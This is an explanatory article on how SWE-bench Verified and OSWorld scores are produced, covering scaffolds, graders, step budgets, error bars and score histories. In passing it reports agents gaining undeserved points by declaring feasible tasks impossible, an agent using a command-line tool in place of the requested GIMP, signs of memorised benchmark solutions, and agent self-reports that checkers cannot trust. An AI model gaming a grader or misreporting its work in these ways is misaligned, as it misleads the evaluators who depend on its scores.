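# What SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld scores say about the reliability of AI agents over many steps

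## What is an agent benchmark, and what does its score count?

An AI agent is a language model that takes an action on a computer, receives the result, and repeats this loop until it stops. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way to check which ones an agent completed. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes, and companies increasingly use it when deciding which model to deploy.

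SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are two widely used agent benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets the code of an open-source Python project and a written report of a problem in it, and has to fix the problem. In OSWorld, the agent has to complete a short task on a desktop computer, using the screen, mouse and keyboard. Leading models have passed 80% on both. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports scores above 80% on SWE-bench Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor to OSWorld, cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a corrected version of the original tasks. Whether a score of about 80% means that the agent works four times out of five depends on how the score was produced.

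### The loop

One sample task in Anthropic's guide is to fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. In one possible run, the agent lists the project's files and opens the one that handles logins. It finds that the code never checks whether the user typed a password, and adds the check. It runs the project's tests, and one fails because a missing password (as opposed to an empty one) still gets through. It edits the file again, reruns the tests, sees them pass and stops.

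That run took only six steps, while a desktop task can take hundreds. A step is one turn of the loop, in which the agent observes and then acts. The trajectory is the full record of a run's observations, reasoning, actions and final state.

The model only produces text. Software called a scaffold, or harness, turns that text into commands, executes them and feeds the output back to the model. The scaffold also supplies the model's instructions and tools and manages its memory, which matters more as a run goes on. In an account of how its coding agent Codex runs this loop, OpenAI explains that the prompt grows with every turn, while each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Hundreds of tool calls can fill this window. The agent then has to drop or condense some of the text, and the model can no longer see what was dropped unless the agent looks it up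 again.

### The four parts of a benchmark

Every agent benchmark has a task, an environment, a budget and a checker. In one *OSWorld 2.0* workflow, the task is to submit an expense claim. The environment is a desktop computer with working copies of an email account, a bank's website and an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, all in a prepared starting state. The budget is the number of steps the agent may take, which the benchmark's developers set at 150, 300 or 500 in different experiments. The checker is a program that compares the computer's final state with a list of required conditions.

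Checkers inspect the end state because an agent's own report is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. SWE-bench Verified checks code in the same way, by running tests that the agent never saw.

The environment and the budget also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks that agents perform at a command line. The engineers kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, in six settings from strict limits to none. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the loosest setting than in the tightest. This was partly because the system killed programs over brief spikes in memory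 use under strict limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under those limits to 0.5% with no limits. But generous limits also made the test easier, because the agent could use methods that strict limits ruled out, such as installing large software libraries. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

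### A score belongs to a model and its scaffold

A benchmark score depends on the scaffold, which is the software around the model, though people usually quote the score as a fact about the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) reports a tenfold difference between two scaffolds running GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection from the original SWE-bench. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold based on retrieval, in which software looks up passages that seem relevant and puts them into the prompt. It solved 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. Current models are all much stronger than these figures suggest.

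The gaps are smaller now but haven't vanished. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified shifts GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and at 63.2% with a fuller one that adds editing tools. It lists the later Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% with the minimal scaffold and 76.2% with Google's own. According to the survey, settings differ between its sources, so the last gap in particular may mean little.

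How much the scaffold matters is disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, where six leading models score within 4.9 points of one another in a common scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points when it moves from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. They also cite a drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified when a general-purpose scaffold replaced one built for repairing code.

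Newer tests suggest otherwise. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs language models for customers, found that the two strongest models it tested did no better in their makers' own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% with Codex, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% and 69.8% with Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, and the most noticeable difference was in how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) they used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, though for GLM-5.3 even token use hardly changed.

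Most likely, a poor or ill-suited scaffold can severely limit a good model, while the choice among competent scaffolds makes less difference to what a strong recent model can solve. The claim that scaffolds generally matter more than models rests partly on vendors' leaderboards and on pairings chosen from the extremes. Still, as Zhang and colleagues advise, a comparison between two models means little unless both ran in the same scaffold or someone deliberately varied the scaffold and reported the effect. Even one evaluator's results may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its scaffold changed significantly in February 2026 and that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks.

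### Four claims that one number has to carry

Suppose, then, that an agent (model, scaffold and all) scores 80%. Readers tend to take this as support for any of four claims:

- the agent can do this task once;
- it can do it every time;
- it can do longer tasks of the same kind;
- it is competent in general.

The agent usually gets one attempt at each task, and the score is the share of attempts that pass the checker. The score therefore measures only how often the agent succeeds on a single attempt at these tasks within the given budget. Any claim about repeated attempts, other tasks or other budgets is an inference.

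A single benchmark run doesn't show whether an agent would solve the same tasks again. Suppose two agents both score 80% on 500 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 400 tasks and never solves the other 100, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If a task counts only when the agent solves it three times in a row, the steady agent still scores 80%, but the erratic agent scores about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Researchers call this measure pass^k, here with k = 3. The difference matters because users can learn which tasks not to give the steady agent, but the erratic agent's failures follow no such pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its main criticisms of average success rates, and adds that an average also counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same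 failure.

A SWE-bench Verified score is weak evidence of how well an agent handles longer tasks, because few of the benchmark's tasks are long. OpenAI had software developers estimate how long each of the 500 tasks would take a person, and they put 196 at under 15 minutes and only 45 at more than an hour. An agent could fail all 45 and still score 91%. Measuring the effect of length requires sorting tasks by how long they take people and comparing the agent's success rate at each length. The time horizon is based on this comparison and is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated rate, such as 50%.

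The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects. They are not a random sample of programmers' work, let alone of office work, so the score is limited evidence of general competence. OpenAI used the benchmark to judge how far its models could act autonomously, but cautioned that it covered a narrow part of that question and needed other tests beside it.

### How far chance can move a score

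Even the count of single successes has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. What one wants to know is the success rate over the whole pool; what one has is the rate on the sample. The standard error is the typical distance between them. If p is the measured success rate and n the number of tasks, each of which the agent either passes or fails, then

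standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The same score on 108 tasks, the size of OSWorld 2.0, would have a standard error of about 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so it would run from 76.5% to 83.5% with 500 tasks and from roughly 72.5% to 87.5% with 108.

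Comparisons between agents are less certain still, because both scores are uncertain. If two agents each score around 80% on separate samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and a lead has to reach about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On 108 tasks it has to reach nearly 11. When both agents attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task. Agents tend to find the same tasks hard, and this comparison cancels out that shared variation. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the lead needed on 500 tasks falls to about 3.5 points. Scores of 82% and 80%, from one run each, are therefore usually too close to show which agent is better.

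Leaderboards rank models even when the differences between their scores are not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, reanalysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. On *SWE-Serve*'s 53 tasks, a single run that scores 75.5% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Running each task three times reduces that somewhat, but Claude Code's apparent disadvantage on this benchmark may well be due to chance.

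More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty in a score. Miller splits that uncertainty into variation from the choice of tasks in the benchmark and variation between runs. For the steady agent above, all of it comes from the choice of tasks, so a rerun would give 80% again. For the erratic agent, all of it comes from the runs, and four attempts per task would halve the standard error to 0.9 points. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation between runs with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, still left a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and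 small differences there led to different approaches to the whole task.

The standard error of 1.8 points is probably too small, because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks share a project, and an agent that copes well with one project's code may do well on all the tasks from it. Miller found that allowing for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The factor for code repair would have to be measured separately, but it is clear enough that clustering increases the error there too. Differences in computing resources add further uncertainty, so Anthropic advises scepticism towards any lead of less than 3 points until both sides have documented and matched their set-ups.

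## What does a SWE-bench Verified task ask for, and how is it graded?

Every SWE-bench Verified task comes from a fix that a project's own developers made, and the hidden tests used to grade the agent's work come from the same fix.

### From bug reports to tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A developer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Good pull requests often add tests to show that the bug is gone and to catch it if it returns.

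The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 widely used projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates. For each one they installed the project as it stood just before the repair, then ran the tests with and without the repair. A candidate became a task only if it installed and ran, and at least one test failed without the repair and passed with it. They also tried to remove candidates whose tests called a function that the repair had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers check a large sample of them, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 that passed this review.

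Each pull request's changes to test files become the hidden tests, and its remaining changes become the gold patch, the human-written solution (a patch is a file that lists which lines to add and remove). The agent gets the title and description of the issue and the complete code from before the fix. It doesn't see the hidden tests, the gold patch, or the discussion in which the developers settled on their solution. In the original SWE-bench, the average issue has 195 words and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, so a large part of the work is finding the code to change.

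### How the checker reaches a verdict

The checker uses two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place, so they show whether the agent has solved the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and they show whether the agent has broken something that used to work. Jimenez and colleagues describe the grading of a patch as follows:

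1. The checker restores the project to its state before the repair and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch doesn't fit the code, the checker tries to correct its formatting, and the task scores zero if that fails too.
4. It runs the test files that the original pull request changed and records the result of every test.
5. It marks the task as solved if all the FAIL_TO_PASS tests and all the PASS_TO_PASS tests pass. A test that produces no result counts as failed.

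The typical task in the original set has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so usually only one test checks whether the agent has solved the problem. The checker never compares the agent's patch with the gold patch, so an agent can pass with a quite different solution. An agent can also pass after damaging a distant part of the project, because the checker runs only the test files from the pull request.

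There is no partial credit. A patch that has no effect, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks a neighbouring feature, and a patch that leaves the bug in place and also breaks the feature all score zero.

### A worked example

OpenAI published one task from sympy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good one. Sympy has a function called `kernS` that turns text into a mathematical expression. According to the issue, the following call crashes:

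`kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")`

According to the error message in the issue, the line `hit = kern in s` uses the variable `kern` before it has a value.

An agent might start by searching the project for `kernS` and opening the file that defines it. It could run the call from the issue to reproduce the crash, then read the function to find out how the program can reach that line while `kern` is still empty. After changing the code to prevent this, it could repeat the call and run sympy's existing tests.

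The developers who originally fixed the bug had added this line to sympy's tests:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

An `assert` line makes a test fail unless the statement after it is true. On the old code, `kernS` crashes before Python can compare anything, so the test fails. After a correct repair, `kernS` returns the expression, the two sides match and the test passes, which makes it a FAIL_TO_PASS test. The repaired function has to return the right answer, not just avoid the crash. The PASS_TO_PASS tests check that a repair for this input hasn't broken others.

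The developers who reviewed the task for OpenAI found nothing wrong with it. The issue contains an input that triggers the bug, and the hidden test uses the same input, so an agent that reproduces the problem from the issue has more or less written the test itself. Many bug reports in ordinary work are vaguer, but OpenAI's reviewers rejected tasks with vague descriptions because no test could grade them fairly.

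### What the 500 tasks are like

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. The five largest projects (Django, sympy, Sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn) supply over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%. An agent that solved 90% of the Django tasks and 60% of the others would score about 75%, and nobody could tell from that figure how much weaker it was outside Django.

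According to an Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The repairs are small, and the time estimates that OpenAI collected rise with the amount of code in the gold patch:

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
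| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 50 (for 1 to 4 hours) |

Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an average of about 17 changed lines for a sample of gold patches from three of the projects. The pull requests in an earlier study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, averaged over 500 lines.

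The time estimates are rough and possibly too low. They assume the engineer can work out the solution. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the bugs in the shortest category, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the projects well.

OpenAI included every long task that passed the review and filled the remaining places at random, so it did not deliberately favour short tasks. The reviewers examined 1,699 tasks and judged that about 22% of them, or some 375, would take over an hour. Only 45 of these passed, roughly one in eight, compared with about one in three of all the tasks examined. A larger change probably leaves more details open, which makes the issue and the tests less likely to match on all of them. If so, requiring clear descriptions and fair tests itself shifts a benchmark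 of this kind towards short tasks.

Models tend to solve a smaller share of the tasks with longer time estimates. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, ran 88 combinations of model and scaffold, nearly all of them with mini-SWE-agent. On its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (September 2026), GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of those between one and four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98%, 97% and 90% of the same groups. The one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, so its percentages are imprecise, and the newest models may do almost as well on the longer repairs as on the short ones.

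### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks with a retrieval scaffold and no agent loop. By March 2024, an agent called SWE-agent had reached 12.47%, according to the timeline on the SWE-bench website.

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it with the best of several scaffolds. The same model had scored 16% on the original benchmark, so changing the selection of tasks alone roughly doubled its score. HAL, a Princeton University leaderboard, later listed 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a run that its team reproduced.

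OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its publication. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 80.9% in November 2025. Progress seemed to be stalling, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores because of faulty tests and signs that models had memorised solutions. But scores soon rose again. R&D World (2026) collected these from Anthropic's system cards, which are a developer's reports on the testing of new models: 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) still has a section on the benchmark.

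Nearly all the figures since 2025 in this history come from the developers' own runs, which follow no common procedure. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks wouldn't run on their computers. Anthropic's later evaluations cover all 500. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, Anthropic's June system card usually reports an average over five trials at maximum effort, and it takes rivals' results from their own publications.

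Running every model in the same scaffold removes some of these differences. For its main comparison, the SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, where the only tool is a command line. The team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of this scaffold may not be comparable, because the model issues commands differently in each. Epoch AI uses its own scaffold, which has a command line and tools for editing files. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's recorded history that contains the human solution. Epoch's upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so it had to retest the most important models.

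Vals AI's results allow a direct comparison with the developers' figures. The developers' figures for the four older models below come from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, and those for the other two models come from R&D World.

| Model | Developer's own figure | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
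| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The developers' figures are 2 to 6 points higher for the four older models and identical for the two newer ones. The two exact matches must be partly luck, given how much a score can vary between runs. Elaborate scaffolds can't explain the recent rise in scores, because it also appears with the minimal scaffold that Vals AI used for every model. With that scaffold, GPT-5 scored 69.0% and the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 97.0%. The next two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within a point of Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because there is hardly any room left for their scores to differ.

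### What a pass shows about multi-step work

In a scaffold like mini-SWE-agent, the model has to search the project and edit the right lines, one command at a time. The search is part of the difficulty. In the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose the files and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the gold patch changes. It solved 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines near the repair.

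A pass is weaker evidence that an agent can test its own work and recover from mistakes, because only the final patch is graded. An agent that guesses the right fix immediately gets the same result as one that tries three repairs, sees two fail and keeps the third. Only the trajectory, the record of the agent's steps, distinguishes the two cases.

Some systems have done well without choosing their own steps. GPT-4o's 33.2% came from Agentless, a scaffold that takes a model through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing repairs and testing them. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, but the same model scored only 33% in Epoch AI's scaffold at the time, where it had to decide what to do next and call the tools itself. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call those tools correctly. R1-0528, at least, was much better at repairing code than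 at acting as an agent. The high scores of 2026 with mini-SWE-agent are better evidence of the ability to act as an agent, since the model decides what to do next in that scaffold.

Most runs are fairly short. Netsch (2025), in *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, reports that his company's agent averaged under 19 steps per task and claims that competitors' agents took twice as many. That would put a typical run in mid-2025 at around 40 steps, though this estimate relies on a vendor's figures, and averages for the newest models may differ. Evaluators allow far more steps. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic*, which runs a small version of the benchmark, has a default limit of 250. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took about three minutes per task and Claude Opus 5 took almost ten.

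The same runs used roughly 500,000 tokens per task for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.1 million for Claude Opus 5. These totals are much larger than the history the agent has to keep track of, because the model receives the whole history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens to the history, the model reads about *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens altogether, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. A run of 40 steps that adds 1,200 tokens each time would come to 984,000 tokens, although the history never exceeds 48,000, which fits easily into the context window of a current model. An agent can therefore pass most of these tasks without condensing its history or working from notes, which it must do in runs of several hundred steps.

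## What does an OSWorld task ask for, and how is it graded?

SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the developers who fixed each bug. Nobody writes tests for ordinary desktop chores such as clearing cookies or copying a worksheet, so OSWorld had to supply its own checks. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours in total on the 369 tasks, over more than three months.

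### Short requests from ordinary users

The students took many of the requests from forums, tutorials and video sites such as TikTok, and favoured those with many views or votes. They found few examples online that involved several applications, so they devised most of the multi-application tasks themselves. Another 84 tasks come from earlier benchmarks. The wording is often close to how people write. In one task, for example, a user has closed the panel on the left of a presentation and doesn't know how to get it back.

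All 369 tasks use free software on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The last column shows the number of deliberately impossible tasks, for which the agent should say that the task can't be done.

| Software | Tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 |
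| Operating system (files, settings, terminal) | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 |

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, says on the benchmark's website that evaluators may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so many scores are based on 361 tasks.

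Most OSWorld tasks are short. Students who attempted them for comparison took a median of 112 seconds. According to an analysis cited in Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, the median task can be done in six actions, counting each click, text entry and keyboard command as one. One six-action task asks the agent to fill the background of an image already open in GIMP with green. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One that needs 104 asks the agent to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer, with a median of roughly 1.6 hours of skilled human time, according to Epoch AI.

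### What the agent sees and does

Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The agent can't damage the real computer, and the evaluator can return the virtual machine to a saved state before the next run.

At every step the agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The accessibility tree is a text description of the screen that operating systems provide for assistive tools such as screen readers. It lists each button, menu and text field with its name, position and state. An agent with the tree can look up a button's coordinates, while an agent with only a screenshot has to work them out from the image. A raw tree can contain millions of tokens, so Xie and colleagues removed everything inessential. The trimmed tree fit within 6,000 tokens for about 90% of the screens they sampled.

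The agent replies with Python code that operates the mouse and keyboard. `click(300, 540)` clicks a point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` presses the keys for copying. The code can contain loops, so one step can include many clicks. The agent can also choose the special actions WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last of which declares the task impossible. The run ends when the agent chooses DONE or FAIL or uses up its steps.

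In the 2024 experiments, the best agent was GPT-4 using the accessibility tree alone, without screenshots, which scored 12.24%. No agent that relied on screenshots alone scored above 5.80%. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. The agents often wrote a sensible plan in their code comments and then clicked in the wrong place.

### One task from start to finish

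In one published task, a user wants the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions from a folder. A configuration file lists what the environment should do before and after the agent's run.

First, the environment restores the virtual machine to its saved state, downloads the spreadsheet `my_bookkeeping.xlsx` and pictures of the receipts, and opens the spreadsheet. The agent therefore starts in the middle of somebody's work, which is when people often ask for help.

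The agent might then open each receipt, read the date and the amount, return to the spreadsheet, type a new row and finally choose DONE.

Before grading, the environment brings the spreadsheet window to the front. In some tasks it also saves open files. It then copies the spreadsheet out of the virtual machine, downloads a reference version called `my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx` and runs `compare_table` on the two files. The rules for this task specify which cells must match and allow approximate matches.

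Other tasks need other evidence, and Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. Three of their examples show the range:

| Task | What the environment fetches | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the cookies that Amazon has saved | The browser's cookies | No Amazon cookie is left |
| Rename a worksheet, copy it and place the copy | The spreadsheet and a reference version | Sheet names and contents match |
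| Add everyone who hasn't paid tuition to an email draft | The accessibility tree of the email window | The right addresses are in the "To" field |

A checker can also award a fraction of a point for a partly achieved goal. GPT-4's score of 12.24% corresponds to 45.2 of 369 tasks, so it probably includes such fractions. Unlike a SWE-bench score, then, an OSWorld success rate is not exactly the share of tasks completed.

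How the agent reaches the final state doesn't affect its score. One early agent was told to cut a clip from a video with GIMP but used a command-line program instead, which a check of the finished video alone can't detect. Grading by the final state also required the researchers to foresee every acceptable result. Unlike SWE-bench's hidden tests, a comparison with a reference file may reject a correct spreadsheet because it is arranged differently.

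Each task starts from one prepared state, and small changes to that state can lower an agent's success rate. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent based on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, succeeded about 51% of the time. When they moved the window, shrank it or covered the screen with other programs, the success rate fell to between 15% and 36.5%, depending on the change. Current models may handle such changes much better, but the ordinary OSWorld score doesn't measure this.

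### Tasks that nobody can complete

Thirty tasks ask for something the software can't do. In some cases its makers have dropped the feature, and in others the user who asked about it online wrongly believed it existed. The agent gets the point only if it answers FAIL. Ten of these tasks involve GIMP, and they make up more than a third of all GIMP tasks.

Testing whether an agent admits that it can't do a task is useful, but a FAIL answer by itself is weak evidence that the agent understood why. A program that answered FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%, which is more than any of the screenshot-only agents scored in 2024. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including one based on Gemini Pro, gave up too readily and gained undeserved points by answering FAIL. The problem matters less now that scores exceed 80%, because an agent that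 often refused feasible tasks couldn't score that high.

It is also hard to be certain that a task is impossible. The researchers had marked a request to customise the background of VS Code as infeasible because the built-in options didn't allow it. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says they hadn't considered that an agent could install an extension. Such cases were among the roughly 300 problems that led to OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version from July 2025.

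### How much of the work needs a mouse

Almost half of OSWorld's tasks require little or no clicking, although the benchmark is known as a test of using a computer through its screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In one, the user asks the agent to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line.

In another 30% of the tasks, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet the user means, but a short script can do the rest. One of the two reviewers classified every task and the other checked a random sample, so these shares depend on their judgement, and other reviewers might reach somewhat different figures.

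Agents do use such shortcuts. Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents confined to the graphical interface. Some agents that lacked these tools still installed software packages for editing spreadsheets. A higher score may reflect better scripting as much as better use of menus and buttons. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a spreadsheet filled in. But a company that wants an agent to operate old software with no scripting access should care mainly about the other half of the tasks, and the overall score doesn't show how the agent did on those.

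The agent also has to guess what the user wants. One task asks it to align the first text box on each of three slides. One of Epoch AI's reviewers found it unclear whether this meant moving the box or aligning the text inside it, while the other thought it more clearly meant the text. The checker expects the text to be aligned, so an agent that moved the boxes would fail even if it had no trouble using the presentation software.

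### Step budgets and frameworks

As with SWE-bench, the same model can get very different scores depending on the set-up. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of XLANG Lab's official results from August 2026, includes these scores for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three step budgets:

| Maximum steps | o3 alone | o3 in Agent S2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
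| 15 | 9.1% | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 56.0% | 62.9% |

XLANG Lab calls Agent S2.5 an agentic framework, meaning a scaffold that organises one or more models into a fixed workflow. Typically, one model plans the next action and another, trained for the purpose, finds the right place on the screen. o3 scored more than twice as high in Agent S2.5 as on its own at every budget.

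o3 probably struggled mostly with finding the right place on the screen. When researchers paired it with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate screen elements, the pair reached 51.0% with 100 steps. This fits the earlier finding that agents with good plans failed because of inaccurate clicks. o3's 23.0% score therefore badly understates how well it could plan a desktop task.

The original experiments allowed only 15 steps, which Xie and colleagues considered enough for most tasks, but the agents of 2025 needed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 points higher with 100 steps than with 15, so roughly a third of its successes depended on the larger limit. Most of the gain was already there with a limit of 50 steps. The extra 1.8 points for Agent S2.5 between 50 and 100 steps could easily be chance, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower with 100 steps (41.4%) than with 50 (43.9%). These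 are single runs, and a score near 50% on 361 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

These agents' successful runs were therefore longer than the six-action minimum suggests, but probably few needed more than 50 steps. Some systems needed far fewer. The GBOX Agent framework scored 64.2% within 15 steps in November 2025, though one framework may do more in a step than another. A high OSWorld score is good evidence that an agent can handle short sequences of actions, but weak evidence that it would stay coherent over several hundred.

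### Scores from 2024 to 2026

For the verified results, XLANG Lab runs the submitted agents itself or accepts records from institutions it trusts. This table shows the highest scores at six points in time. The first row comes from the original paper, and the rest come from Yutori's copy.

| Date | Best model alone, using screenshots | Best framework |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision, 5.8% | (none tested) |
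| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | CoACT-1, 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

The two Agent S3 entries made ten attempts at each task and selected one. With one attempt per task, the GPT-5 version averaged 62.6% over ten runs.

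The 2024 figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, because the 2024 agents had only 15 steps and worked on the unrepaired tasks. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 update altered most instructions and checkers, and the maintainers later changed another 10% or so of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, which can make them harder or easier from one month to the next. These changes make small differences between years hard to interpret, but they can't account for a rise from under 6% to 86%.

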